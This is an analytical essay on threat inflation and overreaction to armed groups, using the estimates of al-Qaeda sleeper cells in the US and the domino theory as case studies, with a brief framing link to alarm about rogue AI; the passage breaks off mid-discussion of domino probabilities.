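# Threat inflation and overreaction to armed groups, and what they imply for alarm about rogue AI

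## What threat inflation, overreaction and underestimation mean

Governments have to judge how dangerous an armed group is before it has shown what it can do. Critics usually complain that officials fail to notice the rise of non-state groups, meaning organised groups outside government that use or plan violence, such as insurgencies, terrorist networks and gangs. But critics also say that officials see enemies who don't exist, or spend more on fighting real ones than those enemies could ever have cost.

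Within two years, American officials were accused of first underestimating a threat and then inflating threats. They failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001 by al-Qaeda, a jihadist network, and investigators blamed a failure of imagination. Afterwards, according to a history of threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, officials believed almost any raw report and grossly overestimated how many al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

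Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, pointed out that nobody knew whether overreaction or underreaction was more common, yet scholars of surprise attack had concentrated on cases where the response was too weak and too late. Their advice therefore tends to favor more warnings and earlier action. Meyer worries that this leads to harmful overreaction and then to paralysis, with more warnings than anyone can act on. The question also applies to rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control, because people have to decide how alarmed to be before the harm has happened.

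Anyone counting mistakes about threats first has to define them. "The government got the threat wrong" can describe several different failures, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

### What goes into a threat estimate

A threat estimate is a judgement of how likely a group is to do harm and how much harm it could do. Analysts usually estimate both from what the group wants (intent) and what it is able to do (capability). A militia is a small threat if it has weapons but no wish to attack, or if it wants to attack but has no weapons.

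In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, Lin divides threat assessment slightly differently, into the effects of a successful attack, its feasibility for a particular adversary, and the likelihood that this adversary will try it. Lin also notes that analysts are generally less sure of intent than of capability. For example, a drone can photograph an armed group's training camp, but the pictures cannot show what the group has decided to do. Intent can also change faster than capability, so a correct judgment about it may soon be out of date.

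When information is limited, analysts can fill the gap by assuming the worst. Lin says many of them think they owe policymakers a description of the worst case, so that policymakers know how much harm is possible. That is reasonable, but it causes problems when readers mistake the worst case for the most likely one, which it rarely is.

An estimate can be right about the probability of a threat and wrong about its severity. According to Meyer, the World Health Organization correctly judged how far swine flu would spread in 2009, but was slow to recognise and say that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.

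### The estimate and the response

Britain publishes its estimate of the terrorist threat and its advice on protection as two separate scales. *Threat level and building response plans*, ProtectUK's official guidance for people who run public places, describes both. The national threat level has five steps and indicates how likely an attack is, while the response level has three and indicates how much protection a site needs. The response level is based on the threat level, the site's own weaknesses and the risk its managers face.

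On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre raised the threat level from SUBSTANTIAL (an attack is likely) to SEVERE (an attack is highly likely). According to ProtectUK's *Review your protective security plans* (2026), the rise followed a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, and a longer build-up of threat from individuals and small groups. Organisations were to review their plans, but their response level did not have to change, because ProtectUK's *Threat and Response Levels* recommends the same level, "Heightened", for both SUBSTANTIAL and SEVERE. If the Centre had mistaken one of these threat levels for the other, the recommended response level would have been the same.

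So an accurate estimate of a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sensible response. Suppose that in an invented town the chance of a bomb in the market this year is 1 in 100, and a bomb would do £10 million of harm, counting lives as well as buildings. The expected loss is £100,000. If the police get these figures exactly right and the council then spends £2 million a year on guards, it has overreacted, even if the guards would stop every bomber. Now suppose instead that the police put the chance at 1 in 10, ten times too high, and the council spends £20,000 on bollards that halve the risk. At the true odds the bollards reduce the expected loss by £50,000, which is more than they cost, so the response was sensible despite the inflated estimate.

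An overreaction is a response whose costs exceed the harm it can be expected to prevent. Meyer defines it more broadly, as any action against an exaggerated or illusory threat, or any action taken when much cheaper or less risky means would realistically have worked. That definition would count the bollards as an overreaction, which seems wrong, and it also merges the two questions again. Meyer's account of how a response can go wrong is more useful. A response can be wrong in scale, when it uses up resources that other dangers needed, or wrong in scope, when it makes the original problem worse or creates a new one elsewhere. It can also come too early or too late.

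Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, likewise allows that overreaction can follow from accurate information as well as from overestimates. Evidence that a government spent far too much on countering a threat therefore does not prove that its analysts had exaggerated the threat.

### Definitions of threat inflation

The political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009) collected essays in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* on how American leaders persuade the public that a danger is large, with the Iraq war as the main case. They define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". This definition compares the elites' claims with what somebody with no stake in the answer would have concluded. Such a person can be hard to find, especially when the government holds most of the information, but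 outsiders can try to make the comparison once the documents are released.

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and adds that it "need not involve lying". His example is warning someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories can all be true, but the speaker leaves out that an avalanche on that slope is very unlikely. Officials do the same thing when they describe a terrible possibility and omit its probability. Friedman admits that threat inflation can be hard to tell from prudent warning, particularly when warning is the speaker's job. He also thinks that leaders usually mislead on purpose, but that is part of his theory of interests, and his definition does not require it.

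Others make intention part of the definition. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration. A politician who sincerely believes the danger is huge, and appeals to fear to get something done about it, is practising "threat emphasis". The distinction is morally fair but, as Rosenberg concedes, hard to apply without knowing what the speaker intended. Intent is difficult to establish because people who exaggerate on purpose rarely put that in writing.

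Lin compares the estimate with the threat that actually exists, so he judges some cases differently from Thrall and Cramer. He cites President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the enemy had, that earlier American guesses were "way off", and that the country had been building things it did not need. Those guesses were inflated by Lin's measure because the missiles were not there, but by Thrall and Cramer's measure they were inflated only if they were not a fair reading of what anyone could know before the satellites flew.

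Thrall and Cramer have the better benchmark, and it can be applied without establishing motive. Threat inflation is presenting a threat as greater than the evidence available at the time supports, and underestimation is presenting it as smaller. By these definitions, an official can inflate a threat in good faith, and later events cannot make a fair estimate inflated.

### Unreasonable, or only wrong

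Scholars have argued hardest about what a wrong estimate proves in the case of Iraq, although it was a state rather than an armed group. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The American Interest (2007), reviewing a book by the intelligence scholar Richard Betts, calls the analysis dead wrong but quotes Betts's view that "it was the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". Betts blames the collection of information more than the reasoning.

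Robert Jervis, another scholar of intelligence, mostly agreed about the content. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's book on intelligence failure, says the real fault was that the agencies presented their conclusion with too much certainty. Jervis called their reading of Saddam Hussein's motives "very plausible", and more so than the alternatives. Meyer also accepts that the assessments were mostly correct given the available information, but says that politicians then cherry-picked and distorted them. If this is right, the analysts reached a reasonable conclusion but were too confident in it, and most of the inflation came from politicians.

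The outcome cannot settle such a dispute, because a judgement can turn out right or wrong whether or not it was reasonable. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | The judgement turned out right | The judgement turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable on the evidence of the time** | Three independent informants and a captured map point to a raid on a barracks. The army expects a raid, and the militia attacks. | The army has the same informants and the same map. The militia's leader falls ill, and nobody comes. |
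| **Unreasonable on the evidence of the time** | A minister with one anonymous letter declares a raid certain. The letter was a prank, but a different militia happens to attack that night. | A minister with the same letter declares a raid certain. The letter was a prank, and nobody comes. |

The public is likely to think that the army misjudged the threat because the raid it expected never came, and that the minister judged it well because the raid did come, though both outcomes were a matter of luck. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, makes this worse. Reassurance should also be judged by the evidence available at the time. A minister who ignores the informants and the map has underestimated the threat, even if the leader falls ill that week and no raid comes.

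In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Wolf applied this reasoning to the missing Iraqi weapons, arguing that an unexpected outcome does not show that the earlier estimate was wrong, because calling an event unlikely allows that it may happen. Wolf also suggested that Iraq might have moved or destroyed the weapons around the time of the war. That suggestion has not held up, though the logic has. But the logic is a little too convenient, because anyone who was wrong can blame bad luck, and checking that excuse takes more than one forecast.

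### Misses, false alarms, base rates and calibration

Suppose a security service watches 1,000 small armed groups, and 20 of them mount a major attack within five years. The base rate, the share of all comparable cases in which the outcome occurs, is 2 percent. The service warns about 100 of the groups, including 15 of the 20 attackers. The 5 attackers it did not warn about are misses, which are dangers that materialise without adequate warning. The other 85 warnings are false alarms, which are warnings of a danger that does not materialise.

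This service predicts attacks fairly well. It caught three quarters of the attackers, and a group on its list was more than seven times as likely to attack as a group picked at random. Even so, 85 of its 100 warnings were false alarms because the base rate is low. When so few groups ever attack, even a well-chosen list will consist mostly of groups that never do. The service could try to catch more attackers by warning about more groups. If it had to warn about 300 groups to catch 19 of the 20 attackers, its misses would fall from 5 to 1 and its false alarms would rise from 85 to 281.

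Whether the service inflated the threat depends on what it told ministers. If it said that each group on the list had about a 15 percent chance of attacking, it was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened, and none of the 85 false alarms was threat inflation. If it called an attack by each group "highly likely" on the same evidence, it inflated the threat in all 100 warnings, including the 15 that came true. The same test applies to the misses. Of the 900 groups left off the list, 5 attacked, or 1 in 180. If the service had put their chances at about that level, it did not underestimate them.

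Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and one battle is not enough to tell which. With a hundred such claims, one can check whether generals win about seventy of the battles.

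It also takes numbers and dates, which official warnings often lack. ProtectUK's *Purple Guide Chapter on Counter Terrorism* notes that the British threat level has no expiry date. SEVERE means an attack is "highly likely", without giving a probability, so a year without an attack would not prove the level too high.

Jeffrey Friedman avoided this problem by surveying nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true a little under 60 percent of the time. They also leaned toward accepting whatever statement they were given. Half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but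 they added up to 110. Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to threat inflation, because an official asked whether a group is planning an attack is already inclined to believe it is.

That is plausible, but the surveys measured quick intuitions, and many more people work on an official estimate. Friedman himself cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East, which found that they were instead underconfident.

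## How thousands of al-Qaeda sleepers were estimated in the United States and not found

A sleeper cell is a group of operatives who live quietly in a country while awaiting orders to attack. American officials had good reason to look for such cells after 11 September 2001, because the 19 hijackers had lived in the United States for months or years before they struck. By late 2002 officials were telling reporters that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. The FBI kept looking for them, but in early 2005 it wrote in a secret report that it had not identified a single true sleeper.

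Much of the alarm about al-Qaeda sleepers was threat inflation, and critics often cite it as a plain case. But the officials' figures did not all count the same people, and a few real operatives were found.

### How the count grew

In late 2001 the official numbers were still in the hundreds. President George W. Bush recalled in a memoir that, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, FBI director Robert Mueller told him there were 331 potential al-Qaeda operatives in the country. John Mueller and Stewart (2016) write in *Chasing Ghosts* that virtually none of the 331 turned out to be al-Qaeda operatives. (John Mueller is a political scientist who thinks Americans greatly exaggerate the terrorist threat.) In December 2001 Eggen and Woodward reported in *FBI now has 150 al-Qaida probes* that the bureau had more than 150 open investigations into groups and individuals with possible ties to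 al-Qaeda.

In 2002 some intelligence officials began to say that as many as 5,000 people in the United States might have "some sort of connection to al Qaeda". CBS News' *FBI Tracking Terrorists On U.S. Soil* reported their explanation that this included everyone in the "realm of suspicion", even people who might know of terrorist activities but took no part in them. Officials put the number of hardcore members who might hurt anyone in the low hundreds "or even less". If the true figure was 200, then 24 of every 25 people counted were not dangerous, even by the officials' own reckoning.

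The figure of 5,000 included everyone under suspicion, but news reports soon left out that explanation. The Washington Times reported the figure in July 2002, and other outlets repeated it. OODA Loop's *Thousands in US Suspected of Al Qaeda Ties*, an item in a news digest, called the 5,000 "members and supporters". The Week's *Hunting al Qaida* said that up to 5,000 people "may be linked" to the network, and that the number came from classified intelligence reports and was a jump from earlier assessments in the hundreds. The Irish Examiner's *Al-Qaida in US 'may number 5,000'* described "a network of as many as 5,000 al-Qaida terrorists in America".

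Officials did little to distinguish al-Qaeda's supporters from its operatives. In an interview that Fox News quoted in 2002, Robert Mueller said, "we have people we think are terrorists. They are supporters of Al Qaeda." He added that some of them might be in the country legitimately and had committed no crime. In CNN's *FBI Watching Up to 100 Suspected al Qaeda Operatives* (2002), the correspondent Kelli Arena explained that law enforcement did not know how many operatives or sympathisers there were. She said it had fewer than 100 people under round-the-clock surveillance, and some of those might have done nothing wrong.

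Officials could not count hidden people, so they reasoned from totals they did have. The most important was the number of people who had trained in al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, which was also uncertain. In January 2002, according to the Associated Press' *Al-Qaida tentacles circle the world, Bush contends* (2002), Bush's adviser Karen Hughes said that as many as 100,000 terrorists had trained there. Intelligence experts objected, and the White House backed off. An official explained that the figure included every fighter who had come to Afghanistan since the Soviet occupation began in 1979, many of whom had fought on the side the United States supported. Officials believed that 15,000 to 20,000 people had trained in al-Qaeda's own camps since 1996.

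Even so, a larger estimate resurfaced in July 2003, when, according to CBS News' *Graham*, Senator Bob Graham announced that a congressional investigation had put the total at 70,000 to 120,000. He added that "we have to assume" al-Qaeda had placed some of these people in the United States.

Tom Ridge, the White House's homeland security director, argued from the number of hijackers instead. *Sept. 11*, Kirkland's article for the first anniversary of the attacks, quotes him as saying that it would be "very foolhardy to conclude that there were only 19" infiltrators. Dale Watson, a former head of counterterrorism at the FBI, argued from immigration records. In Rummel and Bergman's television documentary *Chasing the Sleeper Cell*, he points out that about 70,000 Saudi men aged 18 to 35 entered the country between December 2000 and August 2001, and asks: "What were they all doing, and where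 were they?" One of them had helped to recruit men for an al-Qaeda camp. But officials could not estimate the number of sleepers from 70,000 visitors or 20,000 trainees without some idea of what share had come to the United States to attack it, and they had almost no evidence about that share.

The news agency UPI (2002) published the most alarming version of the estimate on 31 October 2002. Half a dozen serving and retired officials told it that, according to secret federal intelligence reports, 2,000 to 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives "trained in Afghanistan or elsewhere" were in the United States. The top figure was the same as in the summer, but it now referred to trained operatives rather than everyone with a connection to al-Qaeda. The estimate combined immigration and census data with the number of people trained in the camps. An FBI source admitted that the results were "only conjectural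 probabilities".

Comparing these estimates with the number of people al-Qaeda had trained would have cast doubt on them. If 15,000 to 20,000 people had been through its camps, 2,000 to 5,000 operatives in the United States would have been equal to between a tenth and a third of that total. The comparison is rough, because some of the supposed operatives might have trained elsewhere. But al-Qaeda was also fighting in Afghanistan and had followers in dozens of other countries, so it is hard to believe that it had sent so many of its people to live quietly in the United States.

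Given the evidence available at the time, the officials who spoke to CBS News exaggerated the threat only a little, since they explained what the figure of 5,000 meant and gave a much smaller one for the people who mattered. The claim that there were 2,000 to 5,000 trained operatives was inflated, because a conjecture from census data cannot support it.

### From several hundred to none

Less than four months later, the official figure had fallen by about 90%. In *War on Terrorism*, a statement to the Senate intelligence committee on 11 February 2003, Robert Mueller (2003) said that the FBI had found a "widespread militant Islamic presence" in the country and strongly suspected several hundred extremists of links to al-Qaeda. He said they were mainly raising money, recruiting and training, but he thought their support structure was good enough for al-Qaeda to use one or more of their groups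 to carry out attacks.

This estimate was more careful than the one in the press. The director also reported that the FBI had charged 197 suspected terrorists and that courts had convicted 99 of them, though he did not say how many of those convictions were for terrorism. But he told the senators that the greatest threat came from al-Qaeda cells "that we have not yet identified". Many of the known cells had joined the network only recently, and he said this meant that older, better established ones might have escaped detection.

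In a secret assessment from April 2004, *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland*, FBI analysts judged that al-Qaeda would tenaciously pursue another attack on the country. Richelson (2012) published the document for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. According to his summary, the FBI had found "extensive support for terrorist causes in the US" but little evidence that sympathisers were planning or carrying out attacks. He adds that few people or organisations in the country had direct connections to al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

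The public did not see this for years. *Terror Tradecraft*, an August 2004 commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still gave the FBI's estimate as "as many as several hundred" al-Qaeda-associated extremists.

ABC News' *Secret FBI report questions Al Qaeda's capabilities* (2005) quoted the main finding of a leaked 32-page FBI report from February 2005: "To date, we have not identified any true 'sleeper' agents in the US". The government had also found no evidence of concealed cells or networks acting as sleepers. The analysts had no doubt that al-Qaeda's leaders intended to attack the United States, but called their capability to do so "unclear". They had some reports that al-Qaeda had tried to recruit and train people for attacks in the country, but could not tell whether it had placed any there.

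The NZ Herald noted that this contradicted earlier statements by prosecutors and by the FBI's director, Robert Mueller. According to ABC News, Mueller testified to the same Senate committee that month that the lack of evidence worried him: "I am concerned about what we are not seeing."

### What an empty search proves

That worry had some basis, because agents can watch or arrest the members of a cell they know about, so any hidden cells may well be the most dangerous ones. But this is not evidence that hidden cells exist. The best evidence on that was the FBI's own search. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the failure to find any cells should have counted against their existence.

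Suppose that *p* is the probability, before the search, that a cell exists, and that *d* is the probability that a year of searching would expose it if it did. A cell that exists escapes for *n* years with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If there is no cell, the search is certain to find nothing. The probability that a cell exists after *n* empty years is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)].

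Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a cell exists. If each year's search has a 30 percent chance of exposing the cell, it would survive three years undetected with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The formula then gives 0.343 / 1.343, or about a 26 percent chance that the cell exists. If each year's search has only a 5 percent chance of exposing it, three years of finding nothing lower the probability only to about 46 percent.

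| Years of searching with nothing found | Chance a cell exists, if a year's search exposes it 30% of the time | Chance a cell exists, if a year's search exposes it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 49% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 26% | 46% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how likely the FBI really was to find a cell. Someone who thinks the search was weak can fairly say that its failure proved little. The failure also proves little to someone who was 90 percent sure at the start that there were cells, because they would still be about 76 percent sure after the better search had found nothing for three years.

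An empty search can lower the probability that a cell exists or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it, because a search is always at least as likely to find nothing when there is no cell as when there is one. It can, however, raise the probability that a cell, if there is one, is well hidden. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a cell exists, and that the yearly chance of exposing it is equally likely to be 30 percent or 5 percent. After three years of finding nothing, the probability that a cell exists has fallen to about 38 percent. But if there is one, the probability that it is the hard-to-find kind has risen from 50 to 71 percent. So Robert Mueller could reasonably have concluded that any remaining cell was probably well hidden, as long as he also thought it less likely than before that there was one.

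The FBI's failure to find any operatives is far stronger evidence against the thousands that officials had spoken of than against a single cell. If 2,000 operatives had been in the country, and each had a 5 percent chance per year of being exposed, the FBI should have found about 285 of them in three years. Even if the chance was only 1 in 1,000 per year, it should have found about six, and the probability of finding none would have been roughly 1 in 400.

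This calculation is too simple because it treats the chance of finding each operative as independent, when arresting one member of a cell will often expose the others. But if the 2,000 had formed 200 cells of ten, a 5 percent yearly chance of finding each cell would still have led the FBI to about 28 of them. A handful of sleepers could quite easily have gone unnoticed, but thousands could have done so only if something they had in common hid nearly all of them from the FBI.

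### John Mueller's argument

The best-known argument that the sleepers never existed is *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (Mueller, 2006), an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* five years after the September 11 attacks. It starts with failed predictions. In 2003, a group of 200 senior officials and business executives thought a terrorist attack worse than September 11 was likely before the end of 2004. In May 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft said that 90 percent of the arrangements for an attack on American soil were complete. Mueller asked why there had been no attack if attacks were as easy and terrorists as capable as officials kept saying.

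John Mueller argues that there were almost no terrorists in the United States, and that few elsewhere had the means or the inclination to attack it. He spends most of the essay trying to rule out other explanations.

Officials usually attributed the lack of attacks to security measures introduced since 2001. John Mueller replies that there had been no international terrorist attacks in the United States in the five years before September 2001 either, when the country was doing much less to protect itself. One or two people with a gun can terrify a city, as two snipers did around Washington in 2002, so the measures would have had to be nearly perfect to prevent every such attack. He doubts that a government that handled Hurricane Katrina so badly could have managed that. Israel had much tighter security and still suffered attacks. It had become harder for terrorists to enter the United States,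 but between 1,000 and 4,000 people were still crossing the border illegally every day.

Others thought the invasion of Afghanistan had crippled al-Qaeda. But the men who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 had never been to Afghanistan. They made 13 bombs, ten of which exploded on schedule and killed 191 people. Nor could the war in Iraq have drawn away every potential attacker, since terrorists sympathetic to al-Qaeda had carried out attacks in Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Turkey and Britain.

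John Mueller disputed the suggestion that American Muslims were too well integrated to support terrorism. He thought British Muslims were also well integrated, yet terrorists had bombed London in 2005, while Germany, France and Norway had less integrated Muslim communities and had not yet suffered al-Qaeda attacks. In any case, a tiny conspiracy does not need a community around it, and al-Qaeda had ordered the September 11 hijackers to keep away from mosques and American Muslims.

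The last explanation was that al-Qaeda was biding its time. John Mueller questions why it would need to wait so long. The September 11 attacks took about two years to prepare, and the Madrid bombers went from first idea to explosion in under six months. He adds that patient terrorists would have no reason to keep announcing attacks. In 2003 al-Qaeda's leaders promised attacks in a long list of countries, but three years later bombs had gone off in only four of them.

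John Mueller also points out how little the search produced. The government had fingerprinted and registered some 80,000 Arab and Muslim immigrants, called in another 8,000 for FBI interviews and imprisoned more than 5,000 foreign nationals. According to the law professor David Cole, whom Mueller cites, these measures had not led to a single conviction for a terrorist crime.

These replies are strong against the view that a single cause explains why there were so few attacks, but weaker against the view that several causes contributed. If better border checks, the loss of the Afghan camps, the distraction of Iraq and a less sympathetic population had each halved the number of attacks, together they would have cut it to one sixteenth, without any of them being close to perfect. John Mueller's examples show that each obstacle could be overcome, but not that it made no difference.

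John Mueller's essay uses the five quiet years before September 2001 to argue that the absence of attacks did not depend on security. But those years ended in nearly 3,000 deaths, so a quiet period of that length is poor evidence that no large attack is coming. Mueller also says the hijackers got no help from al-Qaeda operatives based in the United States because none seem to have existed. He may be right that there were no helpers, but the hijackers were themselves operatives who had been living there.

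John Mueller is no more careful with the original figure than the press was. His essay gives the intelligence estimate as "as many as 5,000" terrorists and supporters but omits that officials put the dangerous core in the low hundreds or fewer. The introduction to his book with Stewart retells the UPI story but omits the FBI source's admission that the numbers were conjecture. Both omissions make the officials look more foolish than they were.

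Still, John Mueller's position on the main factual question has held up well. In a later essay posted by the Cato Institute, he put the number of trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States in 2002 at "close to zero". The prosecutions of the following years are the best test of that estimate.

### The people the government caught

FBI agents arrested several North African men in Detroit within days of the September attacks. In August 2002 a grand jury indicted a group there as "a 'sleeper' operation combat group" (quoted in Kirkland), although prosecutors tied it to an Islamist movement other than al-Qaeda. Robert Mueller listed the Detroit charges among the FBI's successes in the 2003 statement. In June 2003 a jury convicted two of the men of conspiring to support terrorism and a third of document fraud only, and acquitted a fourth. The Justice Department then reviewed the case and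 found that its own prosecutors had withheld evidence helpful to the defence. In September 2004 it asked the judge to throw out the terrorism convictions, the only ones in which a jury had found something like a sleeper cell, and he did.

The Lackawanna case is harder to classify. In the spring of 2001, seven friends from this small town near Buffalo, New York, told their families they were going to Pakistan to study religion, but went to an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Rummel and Bergman write that someone in the town sent the FBI a letter about the trip, but the Buffalo office had one agent working on international terrorism, and he could not prove anything. In 2002, they write, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay confirmed that al-Qaeda had been recruiting in the town, and the FBI then put the men under constant surveillance and sent two briefings a day to Washington.

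The surveillance turned up no plot, and the local police chief said that if the men were a sleeper cell, "they were deep asleep." CIA analysts decided that a wedding mentioned in one man's emails was code for an attack, and their warning reached the White House before anyone had asked the FBI in Buffalo, which knew that the man was about to get married. It was harder to find an innocent explanation for another of his emails, about a coming "meal" that only those with faith would withstand.

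Six of the men pleaded guilty in 2003 to supporting al-Qaeda, essentially by training with it, and no court found that they had planned an attack. They were Americans with a real al-Qaeda connection, and ignoring them would have been negligent. They count among the people with "some sort of connection", but nobody showed that they were part of the dangerous core.

Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver, only just counts as an al-Qaeda operative in the United States. He had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, al-Qaeda's operations chief and the planner of the September 11 attacks, asked him to look into cutting the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. After inspecting the bridge, Faris sent back a coded message that the plan was unlikely to work. He pleaded guilty in 2003. In an essay, John Mueller mocks people who talked about "taking down the Brooklyn Bridge with a blowtorch"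 as deranged or merely boasting. That is fair about the plan, but Mueller misses that Mohammed had ordered the work.

Ali al-Marri's case is the strongest evidence against John Mueller's argument. Al-Marri, a Qatari, arrived with his family on 10 September 2001, supposedly to study in Peoria, Illinois. The FBI arrested him that December. In 2003 Bush declared him an enemy combatant and handed him to the military, which held him in a naval jail for more than five years. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to support al-Qaeda. He admitted that he had trained in its camps, that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had told him to enter the country by 10 September and stay indefinitely, and that he had researched cyanide.

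That is almost the definition of a sleeper, and it is hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement in 2005 that it had not identified any. By then the government had al-Marri in custody and had publicly accused him of being an al-Qaeda operative. Perhaps the analysts defined a "true" sleeper narrowly, or counted only people still at large. John Mueller's essay does not mention him. Nobody can know what al-Marri would have done if the FBI had left him alone.

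So there was at least one sleeper in late 2001, and there may have been a few more whom nobody caught, but this is far fewer than thousands. By July 2007, American intelligence agencies had since 2001 discovered "only a handful of individuals" in the country with ties to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, according to their National Intelligence Estimate, as quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S.: Government Report Says Al-Qaeda Planning New U.S. Attacks* (2007). John Mueller and Stewart later counted 62 cases of Islamist plots against the United States since 2001, involving about 100 people. Almost none of the plotters based in the country had any connection to al-Qaeda.

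The agencies still considered al-Qaeda a danger in 2007. They judged that it would try harder to place operatives in the United States and that it had "protected or regenerated key elements" of its ability to attack the country, including a refuge in Pakistan's tribal areas (The Washington Times, 2007). They also thought that worldwide counterterrorism efforts had constrained al-Qaeda and helped disrupt plots, the explanation John Mueller had dismissed the year before.

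The forecast about new operatives came true at least once. In 2008 Najibullah Zazi, an Afghan immigrant who had grown up in New York, flew to Pakistan with two school friends to fight for the Taliban. Al-Qaeda trained them and persuaded them to return home and attack the United States instead. In September 2009 Zazi drove from Colorado to New York with homemade explosives, which he and his friends planned to use to bomb the subway.

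Zazi was a teenager in New York in 2002, so his plot does not support the estimates made that year. It does count against John Mueller's 2006 description of al-Qaeda as an enemy that "scarcely exists" inside the United States, at least as a guide to the years that followed. Because surveillance stopped the attack, it also counts against his view that security measures could not explain much. American intelligence had intercepted an email in which Zazi told a contact in Pakistan that "the marriage is ready". The marriage was code for the bombing, although CIA analysts had been wrong to read the Lackawanna wedding as code.

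## How domino reasoning turns a local loss into a general collapse

The officials who feared thousands of sleepers overestimated how many enemies they had. Officials can also judge an armed group's strength correctly and still overestimate the danger, because they expect its first victory to lead to many others. They expect that if an insurgency takes one country, the neighbours will weaken and the whole region will soon fall. Americans called this the domino theory, and from the late 1940s to the 1970s they applied it mainly to communist movements in Asia.

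Domino reasoning takes its name from a press conference on 7 April 1954. France was losing a war in Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) to the Vietminh, a communist-led Vietnamese nationalist movement, and a reporter asked US President Eisenhower why the region mattered. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1954), he mentioned its tin and tungsten, and the people who would pass under a dictatorship. He then described a row of dominoes and said that if you knocked over the first, it was a "certainty" that the last would "go over very quickly". He also described a "possible sequence of events" in which the communists took Indochina, Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia, and then threatened Australia and New Zealand.

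In *The Domino Theory*, a history of the idea, Moïse points out that Eisenhower's words "certainty" and "possible" contradict each other, and doubts that Eisenhower thought the collapse was certain. The day before he used those words, Eisenhower had told his National Security Council that he disliked the notion that losing Indochina necessarily meant losing the rest of Southeast Asia. When the French lost the decisive battle a month later, he calmly explained that he was working to keep the other dominoes standing.

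The fear is much older than communism. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes the count-duke of Olivares, Spain's chief minister, who warned in 1635 that if Spain lost Milan, Flanders or Germany, the rest of its empire would follow.

### Three ways for a collapse to spread

The image of falling dominoes doesn't show what pushes each one over. People who used it usually had some mixture of three causes in mind.

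The simplest mechanism is physical spread, in which fighters and weapons cross a border or the new government arms rebels next door. Anyone can check on a map where this could happen. Vietnam's neighbours had some reason to worry, since Moïse notes that communism had usually spread between neighbours, with only the Soviet Union and Cuba as exceptions by the time of the war. But Cambodia was the only neighbour of Vietnam that did not already border a communist country. Burma had a long and almost undefended border with China, but did not fall when China became communist in 1949. Eisenhower nevertheless expected Burma to fall after Indochina, which barely touched it and had about 5 percent of China's population.

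An insurgency's victory can also encourage rebels elsewhere, who decide that they could win too. This does not require a shared border, so it could in principle happen anywhere, but the rebels still need recruits, weapons and a weak government to fight.

The last is a loss of credibility, in which governments that relied on the United States conclude that it will not defend them and make terms with its enemies, who become bolder. Moïse thinks this was the core of the theory from the start. An official 1964 paper, *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, called the war a "test case" of American ability to help a country defeat a communist insurgency.

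A forecast that mixes these causes is hard to refute. If a critic objects that Burma hardly borders Indochina, a defender of the forecast can appeal to Burmese morale instead. If the critic then says the Burmese never relied on American protection, the defender can return to the argument about geography.

### What a chain of likely steps adds up to

Eisenhower named five losses. Suppose the first was 70 percent likely, and each later one was 70 percent likely if the one before it had happened and impossible if it had not. The probability of all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, even though each step is more likely than not. On average, the communists would take slightly fewer than two of the five. Each step would have to be about 98 percent likely for Indonesia, the last in the row, to be 90 percent likely to fall.

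This calculation does not refute every domino forecast, because it assumes that the countries can only fall in sequence. A loss of credibility could affect them all at once. Suppose that Indochina has already fallen and that each of the other four countries has a 70 percent chance of following.

| How the four remaining countries depend on each other | Average number that fall | Chance that all four fall |
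|---|---|---|
| Each can fall only after the one before it | 1.8 | 24% |
| Each decides separately | 2.8 | 24% |
| All four depend on the same thing, such as whether Americans will fight again | 2.8 | 70% |

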